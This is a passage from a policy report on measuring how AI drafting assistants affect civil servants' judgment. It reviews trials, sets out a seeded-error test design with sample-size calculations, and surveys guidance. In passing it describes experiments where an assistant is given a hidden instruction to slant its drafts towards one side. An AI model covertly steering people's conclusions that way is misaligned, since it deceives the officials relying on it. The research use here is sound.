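| Data | Time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

AI improved the quality of answers on the document task by 17% and reduced the time taken by 34%. On the data task, it lowered scores by 12% and did not significantly change the time taken. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the rest timed themselves.

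The researchers had let staff choose their task because they feared more people would drop out otherwise. As a result, the data task attracted people who were already good at data analysis, and the group without AI got most of it right. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the result, since AI can add little to the work of people who already do the task well.

This self-selection makes it hard to compare the two tasks or to predict how the bank's other staff would do. But within each task, participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so self-selection doesn't explain why the AI group scored lower than the control group on the data task. The tool therefore seems to have led some capable people into mistakes, though the scores don't show whether they accepted wrong output or had trouble using the tool.

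The improvement on the document task may be partly due to the wording of the questions. One question asked whether the insurer had clearly documented its organisational structure. Among answers from people without AI, 35% were some version of "yes" or "no", as were 25% on a similar question. The markers gave such answers 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of answers from the AI group were that short, because the tool usually added detail. Some of the 17% improvement may therefore reflect a better guess at what the markers wanted. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their scores on the first task, the improvement was about 12%.

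People with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report, and less well when they had to gather information from throughout it. The second kind of question is closer to writing a briefing, where the drafter has to combine an evaluation, passenger figures and several hundred consultation replies. Current models are much better than GPT-4o at data analysis and long documents, so the exact figures are out of date. Departments may still find that a tool helps with some tasks and not others, which an average across all their work would hide.

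### A trial that most participants left

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not stay comparable if many people drop out. AVA is an AI research assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. It links its claims to the relevant pages and declines to answer if the reports don't contain enough evidence. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the assistant with people who work on policy and development in governments, universities, charities and companies. Fewer than 5% of them worked for the World Bank.

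Of the 2,764 people who registered, the researchers randomly chose 2,212 to get access to AVA and put the other 552 on a waiting list. Only 243 people with access (11%) and 121 on the waiting list (22%) completed the final survey. People who found AVA useless may have been less likely to respond, and nobody on the waiting list could have skipped the survey for that reason.

Even so, the survey found no significant benefit from access, either in how many hours people thought AI tools had saved them or in how many extra pieces of work they had produced because of AI.

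One reason may be that people on the waiting list were already using other AI services. In the final survey, 80% of them had used one in the past week, compared with 24% of AVA's users. The trial therefore mostly compared AVA with tools such as ChatGPT. Similarly, in Pakistan, 55% of judges in the control group said they frequently used generative AI. As chatbots spread, control groups that work without them will become harder to find.

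Karnatak and colleagues associate continued use of AVA with savings of 2.4–3.9 hours a week. They compared people who returned to AVA with people who used it only once. Those who returned chose to, and may have had more work that suited it.

On the lower of two estimates, the time returning users said AI saved them fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours a week during the trial. Among one-time users, it fell from 4.9 to 2.2 hours. The 2.4 hours is the gap between the two groups at the end. The gap was already about half an hour at the start, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

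Users' opinions were far more positive. Of the 118 users who answered questions about AVA in the final survey, 82% agreed that its answers were accurate and trustworthy, and 76% said it had improved their work. Yet about three-quarters of all users had used it in only one session. The survey did not test whether users would notice an answer that was wrong or left out an important report.

### What the trials measured

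Most of these trials measured time, satisfaction and the quality of the writing. None counted the options people considered. Only the Central Bank of Ireland and the Department for Business and Trade marked people's answers for accuracy, and the department did so for 11 people.

| Trial | Speed or output | Quality of the work | Evidence on conclusions or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT, Pakistan | Court records | Comparisons by a GPT model | Appeals and biased language |
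| Unemployment benefits, Colorado | Timed drafting | Blind comparisons by reviewers | Edits to the model's drafts |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Participants' own timing | Blind marking | Wrong answers on the data task |
| AVA | Users' estimates | Users' opinions | None |
| UK cross-government Copilot trial | Users' estimates | Users' opinions | Users' concerns about accuracy |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries and timed tasks | Blind marking of 11 people's work | Accuracy marks for the same 11 people, and users' reports of invented information |
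| Department for Work and Pensions | Users' estimates | Users' opinions | Users' opinions of accuracy |

The work involved probably explains much of this. Software records logins automatically, and a survey can reach thousands of officials in a week. To find out whether a tool changes conclusions, researchers need people with and without it to decide the same case. Colorado's researchers gave both groups the same claims but compared only the questions. Measuring missed errors also takes more work, because someone has to know what the errors are before the trial starts.

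These gaps make it hard to compare the trials with the experiments on anchoring and over-reliance. The trials did not find that AI made officials' judgment worse, but most could not have detected such an effect. In several trials, a tool that improved officials' decisions without saving time would also have looked like a failure.

Suppose the transport department ran a similar trial with the bus submission. The drafter might finish in three hours instead of five and rate the assistant eight out of ten, and a reviewer might find the paper clearer than last year's. The department would then record the trial as a success, even if the paper left out the bookable minibuses.

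## How can these effects be measured before a wide rollout?

A department could measure most of these effects in a single afternoon by having several hundred officials review the same test briefings, some with AI drafts and some without. About 270 people would have to finish the test. To find out whether officials lose skills, the department would need a second test months later. To find out how they treat real papers, it would need a staged rollout, in which randomly chosen teams get the tool first. No department appears to have published a test like this, but researchers have already used most of its parts.

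A department that skips testing may learn of a problem only after it has spread. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the team behind a British government AI tool, describes a hypothetical analyst who has to write an urgent briefing on an unfamiliar policy. She copies in AI text after a quick look for obvious errors, and other people cite the briefing before anyone discovers that it is wrong. Hypothetical cases like this help a department decide what to look for, but they can't show how often such errors happen.

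### Four cases and four groups

Suppose the transport department gives each official four cases, with ten pages of evidence and 30 minutes for each. One is the bus subsidy, and the others come from old submissions, with enough details changed that nobody recognises what the minister decided. For each case, the official writes short advice with a cost estimate, the options the minister should see and a recommendation.

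The department randomly assigns each official to one of four groups, which differ in what they receive along with the evidence.

| Group | What officials receive in the bus case |
|---|---|
| No draft | The evidence only |
| Colleague's draft | A draft that an official wrote without AI, recommending renewal |
| AI draft in favour | An AI draft recommending renewal |
| AI draft against | An AI draft recommending an end to the subsidy |

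The colleague's draft and the AI draft in favour make the same case at the same length, so that the department can separate the AI's effect from the effect of having any draft. The difference between the two AI groups shows how much officials' conclusions depend on which side the draft takes.

Each group needs several versions of its draft, because if everyone read the same one, their lists of options would look alike whether an official or an AI had written it. Four officials who are not taking part could each draft all four cases, and the department could generate four AI drafts of each case in separate requests.

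Ready-made drafts are suitable for testing people who clear briefings. Junior officials who write with an assistant may also persuade themselves while writing, so testing them would require a live assistant with a hidden instruction to favour one side, as in the farming study.

### Seeding errors and omissions

In two of the four cases, chosen at random for each official, the draft contains two deliberate errors and one deliberate omission. These are the same in the colleague's drafts and the AI drafts. In the bus case, one error could be a journey cost of £6 instead of the £4 given in the evaluation, and the other could be a total that includes money councils would have spent anyway. The omission could be the finding that most routes serve villages with no other public transport.

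This step can follow the caseworker experiment, in which Gosciak and colleagues took their topics from government audits of real mistakes. The experts they consulted, however, were poor at predicting which questions people would find hard. Only 61% of the questions first labelled easy proved easy for caseworkers without a chatbot, and only 52% of those labelled hard proved hard. The transport department should therefore try its seeded errors on 20 or so officials first, and keep a set in which reviewers catch about 60% of the errors, so that the catch rate has room to rise or fall.

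Everyone should also review one short draft without AI before the test, so that the department can adjust for differences in ability. At the Central Bank of Ireland, 49 of 67 people got full marks on the first data task, so its scores barely distinguished stronger analysts from weaker ones. The first document task was harder. Adjusting for it and for people's backgrounds removed about 35% of the unexplained variation in document scores, compared with about 6% for the data task, according to figures from Fitzpatrick and colleagues. With 35% less unexplained variation, a trial needs about a third fewer people to reach the same precision.

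Officials should be told in the instructions that drafts may contain mistakes, as they do at work, but not how many. They also have to consent, and to learn afterwards which drafts were slanted or wrong. The department should keep the test drafts out of its real files, where a later drafter or a search tool might find the £6 figure.

### Recording a first view

In a random half of the cases, officials read the evidence and write down their cost estimate, recommendation and answers to a few factual questions before they see the draft. In the other half, they go straight to the draft, as most would at work.

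The department needs both halves because writing down a view first may change how an official responds to the draft. The official may defend that view out of pride, or notice a disagreement with the draft that they would otherwise have missed. Suppose the two AI drafts move recommendations 30 percentage points apart when officials haven't recorded a view, and 18 points apart when they have. The 30 points would then be the better estimate of the drafts' effect in ordinary work. A difference like this between the halves is harder to detect than the effect of the drafts themselves, so the test would reveal it only if it were large.

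### How far a draft moves a judgment

For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If an official first estimates the ten-year cost of a bus subsidy at £40 million, reads a draft with a figure of £100 million and settles on £70 million, the weight of advice is (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.5. An official who ignores the draft scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1.

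The formula can produce extreme scores when the first estimate is close to the draft's. Someone who starts at £98 million and ends at £90 million scores −4, which would distort an average. The department could decide in advance to exclude first estimates within 10% of the draft's figure and to report the median. It should also ask the no-draft group for a second estimate after the same amount of time, because some people change their minds without any advice.

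Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, so the department has to compare groups for the other half of the cases. Suppose officials who read an AI draft with a figure of £60 million give an average estimate of £66 million, and those who read a draft with a figure of £100 million give an average of £82 million. The £40 million gap between the drafts has produced a £16 million gap between the average estimates, a ratio of 0.4. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the same calculation gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

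The department can measure the draft's influence on the recommendation even though the recommendation has no correct answer. If 55% of officials recommend renewal without a draft, 70% with an AI draft in favour, and 40% with an AI draft against, then the direction of the draft changes the recommendation of about 30 officials in every hundred. That is a lot of influence, given that the draft's direction could depend on the wording of a prompt.

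### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To tell good influence from bad, the department needs factual questions with known answers, such as how many villages would lose their only bus.

The over-reliance rate is how often officials switch to the wrong answer when they were right at first and the draft was wrong. If they switch in 30 of 100 such cases, the rate is 30%. The under-reliance rate is how often officials stay wrong when they were wrong at first and the draft was right. If they stay wrong in 20 of 50 such cases, the rate is 40%. Officials who agreed with the draft from the start count towards neither rate. If officials' first views were not recorded, the department can compare the share of correct answers among officials who saw a wrong draft with the share among those who saw no draft, as in the caseworker experiment.

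These rates can make a useful tool look harmful, because test drafts contain many more errors than normal ones. Suppose that in real work officials use the tool on 1,000 questions, of which they would get 60% right without it, and the draft is wrong on 5%. Of the 50 questions the draft gets wrong, officials would have got 30 right, but over-reliance turns nine of those into mistakes. Of the 950 it gets right, officials would have got 380 wrong, and with the draft they get 228 of those right. The net gain is 219 correct answers. The department would still want to know whether any of the nine new mistakes changed the outcome of a case.

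### Catching errors without crying wolf

An official who objects to every sentence will catch every seeded error, so the department also has to count false alarms, which are objections to correct statements. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of seeded errors that officials flag. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means officials flag correct statements as often as wrong ones. The table shows two invented results in which officials catch fewer errors in an AI draft than in a colleague's.

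| Draft | Seeded errors flagged | Correct statements flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's draft | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| AI draft, first possible result | 45% | 10% | 1.16 |
| AI draft, second possible result | 45% | 5% | 1.52 |

Officials miss the same number of errors in both AI results, but for different reasons. When false alarms stay at 10%, officials have become worse at telling wrong statements from right ones. When false alarms fall to 5%, officials can tell them apart about as well as before but object less often, perhaps because the draft looks finished.

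Each official will see only four seeded errors, so many will catch all or none of them. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the department should calculate d′ for each group as a whole.

Omissions need a separate count, because officials have no sentence to flag. An official catches an omission by asking for the missing finding or adding it to the advice. If 70% of the no-draft group mention the isolated villages unprompted, but only 35% of people with an incomplete AI draft do, the draft has probably directed their attention elsewhere.

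### Counting options across a group

The department should count the distinct options that a group of officials produces together, as well as the number on each list. Before the count, two people who don't know which group wrote which list decide which options are the same. For example, they might count renewing the subsidy at 90% and at 80% of its present rate as one option.

Larger groups will usually list more options, and people will drop out unevenly. A fair comparison uses the average number of distinct options in a random team of fixed size, say five. If n officials finish in a group and nᵢ of them list option i, the expected number for a team of k is the sum, over all options, of:

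1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Each term is the chance that at least one member of the team lists that option. In a group of 68, an option that everyone lists adds 1 to the total. Bookable minibuses would add 0.56 if ten officials listed them, but only 0.07 if one did. The total therefore falls when officials all list the same few options, even if each official lists more. A specialist should also mark which options could work, since a model can produce any number of impractical ones.

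### Testing again without the tool

Six months later, the same officials review two new drafts without AI. Only some of them should have used the assistant in the meantime, so that the two groups can be compared. Suppose detection falls from 60% to 54% among officials with access and from 60% to 58% among those without. The estimated effect of access is the difference between the two changes, a loss of four percentage points.

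The new drafts have to be as hard as the old ones. The department can prepare two sets of drafts. Half of each group would get the first set now and the second later, and the other half would get them in the reverse order. Practice with this kind of test may raise everyone's scores, but the officials without access will have had the same practice. A retest after six months can give only an early warning, because a slow loss among experienced staff would take longer to appear.

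### How many officials the test needs

Suppose the department wants to know whether detection falls from 60% with a colleague's draft to 45% with an AI draft. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The number of independent observations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

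The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% threshold and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875/0.0225, or about 170.

Each official reviews four seeded errors, but the results are not independent, because a careful person tends to catch several. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the department has to multiply the 170 observations needed per group by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. At four observations per official, it then needs 170 × 1.6/4 = 68 officials per group, or 272 across the four groups. At the Central Bank of Ireland, which could not pay people to finish, about a quarter dropped out. If the same share dropped out here, the department would have to recruit about 360 officials.

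The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes only one of them.

| Assumption | Officials needed per group |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 68 |
| Eight seeded errors per official instead of four | 51 |
| A correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 94 |
| A significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% | 115 |
| A fall of 7.5 percentage points instead of 15 | 273 |

Doubling the number of seeded errors reduces the number of officials needed by only a quarter, and a draft full of mistakes would soon make people suspicious. To detect a fall half as large, the department needs four times as many officials. A small ministry may have to run the test jointly with others or accept that it will detect only large effects.

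*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects people's performance, recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false findings in a young field can mislead everyone who builds on them. That makes sense for a researcher announcing a discovery, but a department checking for harm has more to fear from missing a real effect, which a stricter threshold makes more likely unless the department recruits more people. The 5% level (p < 0.05) seems better for the department, as long as it also publishes the margin of error.

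The department should choose one main measure before the trial starts. With six unrelated measures and a 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one shows a false effect is about 26%. Error detection is a sensible choice because answers can be marked right or wrong and the department can act on the results.

### Sixty officials in Sri Lanka

*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a registered trial that would study about 60 mid-level and senior Sri Lankan officials who draft or review policy documents. These are the right kind of participants, but there are too few of them. Half would get an AI platform that answers questions using government documents and international development organisations' evaluations, with links to the sources. The trial is registered to run from 31 July 2026 to 1 January 2028, with access to the platform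 planned from September 2026 to September 2027.

With 30 people per group, the trial can reliably detect only an effect of 0.73 standard deviations or more, according to its registration. An effect that large would put the average official with the platform above about 77% of those without it. The 2026 guidelines suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown, which takes roughly 100 to 175 people per group at the 5% significance level. If the true effect were 0.4, a trial with 30 per group would have about a one in three chance of finding it. Finding no significant effect would therefore be weak evidence that the platform makes no difference.

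A trial that small also tends to exaggerate the effects it does find, because only an unusually large result can reach significance.

The trial will mainly measure attitudes. Officials will answer a 28-item questionnaire on AI tools and the use of evidence in policy, and a single question about their own practice. Favourable answers would be weak evidence about judgment, because staff in Colorado liked an assistant that made no detectable difference to their work. The trial will also examine how officials use evidence in their policy documents. This is a more direct measure of judgment, but a document can cite plenty of evidence and still leave out the finding that matters.

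Adding a seeded-error test would help, but 30 people per group would still be too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. Under the same assumptions as for the transport department, the trial could reliably detect a fall from 60% to about 38%, but would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a fall to 45%.

### Keeping the groups comparable

Officials in the no-draft group may use a chatbot on their phones, much as some ICML reviewers broke the rules. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One pointed out that a patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the test, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

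For a two-hour test, restricted laptops in a supervised room should be enough to prevent secret AI use. Secret use is harder to prevent over months, and it makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose officials catch 60% of errors without AI and 45% with it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used AI, that group's average would fall to 57%. The department would then measure a fall of 12 percentage points instead of 15, and would need 107 officials per group instead of 68 to detect it.

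Removing the rule-breakers from the results would create a different problem, because they may be busier or less careful than their colleagues. The guidelines recommend first comparing everyone by assigned group, then estimating the effect of actual use as a secondary analysis. In the example, the secondary analysis divides the 12 points by the difference in AI use between the groups (100% − 20%), which gives the original 15 points.

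Some people may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, paid 57 experienced software developers to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its estimate of AI's effect on speed was unreliable and probably too low. In the briefing test, the department picks the cases, so officials cannot hold any back, and they agree to take part before they know their group. The heaviest AI users may still decline, so the department should ask those who do how often they use AI.

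The groups should also see their drafts in the same interface. At the Central Bank of Ireland, people without AI had the insurer's report as a PDF, while the AI tool was a web application that sometimes failed for up to three hours during the week of the trial. If the AI drafts in the briefing test had clickable sources and the colleagues' drafts did not, officials might catch more errors in the AI drafts because checking was easier. If links are part of what the department wants to buy, it should add them to the colleagues' drafts too, or test them separately.

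Officials will know whether they are reading an AI draft, and their expectations of AI may affect how they read it. The department can't fully remove this effect, and may not want to, since officials will have the same expectations at work. It can keep the markers from knowing which group each answer came from by removing names and formatting and mixing the answers from all four groups. Two markers should score each answer independently, and the department should check how often they agree before it trusts their scores.

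Model updates matter more in a trial that lasts months than in a test with ready-made drafts, which they do not affect. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start refusing more requests during the planning of a study, and could no longer get the earlier version. A department can ask its supplier to keep one version available, and should record the version, settings and standing instructions either way. If an update reaches everyone with access at the same time, the comparison with officials who lack the tool remains fair, but the result describes the effect of a product that changed during the trial.

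### Officials who know they are in a test

Officials may take more care during a test than usual, as may have happened in Colorado, and this could hide problems that appear when they are busy. This applies to all four groups, so the comparison between them may still be valid even if every score is too high. It will not be valid if the extra care mainly helps officials with AI drafts, for example because they would normally skip the checking.

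The format of the test also affects the results. On 89 of the caseworker questions, Nava's chatbot, which inspired the experiment, was 85% accurate when it could choose from a list of answers and 76% accurate when it had to write its own. Caseworkers also said that only about half of the questions reflected their daily work. Having officials write real advice under a realistic time limit would test something closer to their job than a multiple-choice quiz does, though the answers would take more work to mark.

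Looking for errors in briefings that have already been cleared would be safer than planting errors in live submissions. Planting would test officials when they are not on their guard, but a missed error could reach the minister, so it would be reckless without a reliable way to stop every affected paper. Instead, two specialists could independently check the same 50 cleared briefings against their sources. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The first specialist has found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If that is also the first specialist's overall success rate, the briefings contain about 12/0.6 = 20 errors, although the two have found only 16 between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number of errors is probably higher, because both specialists will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

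### A rollout in stages

The half-day test shows what officials do when given a draft. It can't show whether they will use the tool on the right tasks, what happens along a whole clearance chain, or whether skills fade. A staged rollout can show all three if the department chooses at random who gets the tool first.

HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising who has access to a tool, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use it. Randomising the timing is usually the easiest to defend to staff, since everyone gets the tool in the end. It also takes little extra work, because organisations seldom give a new product to everybody on the same day, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues. The department only has to make the order random. If keen teams go first, the comparison will mix the effect of the tool with the effect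 of their keenness.

Suppose the transport department has 60 policy teams. Twenty get the assistant in January, 20 in July and the last 20 the following January. For the first six months, the department can compare 20 teams that have the assistant with 40 that don't. For the next six, it can compare 40 teams that have it with the remaining 20. It audits a sample of cleared briefings from all the teams, counts the options in each briefing and repeats the unaided test every six months.

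Randomising teams is better than randomising individuals, because colleagues share drafts and templates. A whole clearance chain should start together if possible. Otherwise, a deputy director who is still waiting for the tool will be clearing AI drafts from people who have it. Randomising teams takes more people, since members of a team resemble one another. If the correlation between teammates is 0.05 and eight from each team take part, each group needs about 92 officials instead of 68.

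The Treasury guidance also tells evaluators to record exactly what "business as usual" involves before the tool arrives. In 2026 that probably includes some unofficial use of chatbots. If so, evaluators will be measuring the effect of adding an approved tool to that use. The government's wider evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, now has an annex on "test and learn", which Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book* describes as adapting a programme step by step before assessing it at full scale. This approach suits AI drafting assistants because they will keep changing, but the department should avoid changing the measures at the same time.

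### When should a rollout pause?

The department should decide in advance what results would make it stop. By the time the results arrive, it will have signed a contract and announced the savings, which will make stopping harder. The 2026 guidelines recommend setting these limits before a trial begins but do not specify any for a briefing tool. The limits below are proposals that no study has established.

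| Measure | Proposed reason to pause |
|---|---|
| Error detection | Officials catch at least 10 percentage points fewer seeded errors in AI drafts than in colleagues' drafts |
| Serious errors | Most officials miss an error that would reverse the recommendation, when most catch it in a colleague's draft |
| Reliance | At the tool's real error rate, officials lose more correct answers than they gain |
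| Influence | An AI draft moves recommendations at least 10 points further than a colleague's draft that makes the same case |
| Options | A random team of five lists at least one fewer workable option than a team without a draft |
| Unaided retest | Officials with access fall at least 10 points behind those still waiting |

During a pause, the department would stop giving the tool to more teams and stop using it for the affected task until it had found the cause of the problem and tested a remedy. An assistant that fails on recommendations might still be fine for sorting consultation replies.

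Any such limit will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. With 68 officials per group, the 10-point limit on error detection would stop a harmless tool about 3% of the time and a tool that really lowers detection by 15 points about 82% of the time. It would miss most tools that lower detection by only five points, so passing the test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

Lower detection may also be acceptable if AI drafts contain fewer errors. The test can't show this because it puts the same number of errors in every draft. Suppose a colleague's draft normally contains five errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, leaving two in the final paper. If an AI draft contains three and reviewers catch 45%, about 1.7 remain, so the minister gets a slightly more accurate briefing even though reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors. If the AI draft contained four errors, 2.2 would remain.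 Before ending a pause on these grounds, the department would have to count the errors in ordinary drafts from both colleagues and AI, and check whether the errors reviewers miss are misplaced digits or mistakes that would change the minister's decision.

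## Which ways of working protect an official's own judgment?

In several experiments, people who had to think about a question before seeing the AI's advice relied less on that advice when it was wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this method, or the other main proposals, on officials who write or clear briefings. Most official guidance requires a person to review the tool's output, but it rarely explains how to notice a slanted or incomplete draft.

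| Way of working | Who has taken part in tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the draft | Veterinary radiologists and experiment volunteers | Reading the evidence first |
| Make people ask or wait for the AI's answer | Experiment volunteers | Annoyance, and less benefit when the AI is right |
| Ask for the strongest opposing case | Groups of experiment volunteers | A second argument to read |
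| Try several prompts or models | Only the models themselves | Several answers to compare |
| Have one reviewer work without the draft | Apparently nobody | Hours of a second person's time |

### Recording a view first

Suppose the deputy director works out from the passenger data that the bus subsidy costs about £2.5 million a year, and writes this down before opening a draft that puts it at £4 million. If they later settle on £3.6 million, they can easily see the change and ask whether the draft gave a good reason for it.

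In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found more mixed results among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Some of their independence may therefore be stubbornness, which does more harm as tools get better. Recording findings first took the radiologists no extra time, but it could take an official longer, because they may have to read a long evaluation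 before forming a view.

Recording a view also doesn't stop people from changing it for bad reasons. In the farming study, analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The person who writes the submission could use a lighter version. Helming and Marsh's guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (AlgorithmWatch, June 2026), describe a fictional official called Alex who has to brief a minister on traffic congestion. Before using a chatbot, Alex lists the groups affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager. Alex then labels anything added after using the chatbot, so the manager can see what changed and ask why.

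### Interfaces that make people think

Software can enforce a similar order. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs called cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design showed the suggestion only on request, another made people wait for it, and the third made them answer before seeing it and then let them change their answer.

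These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people only the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A department that adopted such a design might therefore help its most careful officials most, while others turned to a quicker chatbot on their phones. BIT's reflective chatbot did not clearly reduce anchoring, and about a third of its users dropped out.

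Explanations are easier to add but less reliable. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions. They work best when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to check. A link from the draft's £6 journey cost to the right line of the evaluation could meet the first condition, but it wouldn't show the official a finding that the draft left out.

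Designers also have to decide whether accepting or correcting the AI's work should take more effort. When Beck and colleagues made workers type in the correct figure each time they rejected one, the workers let more wrong figures through. A form that makes officials justify changing an AI draft, but not leaving it alone, could likewise lead them to let more errors through.

### Asking the tool again

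An official whose draft favours renewing a bus subsidy can ask the assistant for the strongest case against renewal. This could counteract some of the self-persuasion of drafting, because the official would have the arguments on both sides fresh in mind. Chiang and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), in which a language model argued against an AI's recommendation while groups discussed it. This showed some promise in helping the groups judge when to follow the recommendation, and it usually added little to the workload they reported.

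Officials may not think to ask for an opposing case, since analysts in the farming study often neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A department could therefore require every AI draft to include one. But a model can argue fluently against almost anything, so a persuasive opposing case does not show that the recommendation is wrong. The opposing case may also leave out the same finding as the case for the recommendation.

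Rewording a prompt can show how much the answer depends on the wording. Helming and Marsh recommend a "swap test", in which the official changes the stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation changes too. In their example, a chatbot recommends congestion charges as the best way to reduce traffic, but switches to public transport when the prompt mentions low-income commuters. They also suggest removing a source's name before asking the model to assess its argument. The tests by AlgorithmWatch and Loi show that such swaps can reveal a slant. No study appears to have measured whether officials who use swap tests reach better conclusions.

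Repeating the same prompt hardly improved accuracy in He's tests. Making the model list causes and confounding factors before it answered helped much more. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The prompts take seconds, but six answers of 400 words give the official another 2,400 words to read and compare.

British officials have had conflicting advice on how much to use AI. In September 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* told them to "use as few prompts as possible" to save energy. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, soon had the page changed because he wanted to encourage AI use.

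### A reviewer who has not seen the draft

A department can have one reviewer work only from the evidence, without seeing the AI draft, and give a view before talking to the others. This reduces the chance that everyone makes the same mistake.

In the earlier example, five officials read the same draft, the correlation between their errors was 0.6, and the variance of their average cost estimate was 0.68s². Now suppose that one of the five works without the draft and is just as accurate as the others, but that this person's errors are unrelated to theirs. The variance becomes:

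s²(5 + 12 × 0.6)/25 = 0.49s²

The 5 comes from the officials' individual errors, and the 12 comes from the links among the four who share the draft (six pairs, each counted twice). The typical error of the average falls from about £820,000 to £700,000. It falls further, to about £640,000, if the department gives the independent estimate 41% of the weight instead of 20%. The chance that all five reviewers overlook a missing option, such as the bookable minibuses, falls from 50% to 25%.

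These figures depend on the invented correlation, and an independent reviewer who knows little about buses would help less. The closest evidence is from Skitka's flight simulator study, where two people watching the same screen made about as many errors as one. This result is a reason to give reviewers different material, but it does not show that doing so works.

Loi and Oliver Marsh wrote AlgorithmWatch's piece on chatbots in government in roughly this way. Loi used generative AI for research, argument and writing, while Marsh used it only at the end, to check for problems and omissions. Marsh had the final say when they disagreed about framing. A department could reserve this method for its most important submissions, because the independent reviewer has to read all the evidence.

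### What official guidance requires

British guidance has made officials responsible for checking AI output. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, since withdrawn, told them to challenge a tool's output with their own judgment and knowledge, and to cite the tool in a footnote. The later AI Playbook (UK Government, 2025), which updated and expanded an earlier framework on generative AI, called for "meaningful human control at the right stages".

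In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what guidance covered AI in policy advice and official correspondence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub had replaced the Playbook, and that over 221,000 civil servants had taken part in a training programme that covered drafting advice. The UK Government's principles on the Hub require people to validate all high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, but they don't define a high-risk decision.

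The September page from the Government Digital Service was more specific. Officials had to check that all AI content was correct, treated groups fairly, avoided stereotypes and met accessibility rules. They also had to use their own judgment, tell people that they had used AI and be ready to explain their decisions. According to Koopman, the revised version still makes officials responsible for their work and tells them to check for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness. A bus submission could pass all these checks and still leave out the bookable minibuses.

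The German federal guidelines of 2025 call for "traceable results" and "human oversight", but leave each authority to decide which steps it can use AI for while keeping the result traceable, according to AlgorithmWatch. They also advise officials to try several prompts. Switzerland's AI competence centre requires officials to be able to justify any decision they base on a generative AI tool. The analysts in the farming study could probably have met this requirement, which sounds stricter than Germany's, by repeating the agent's arguments.

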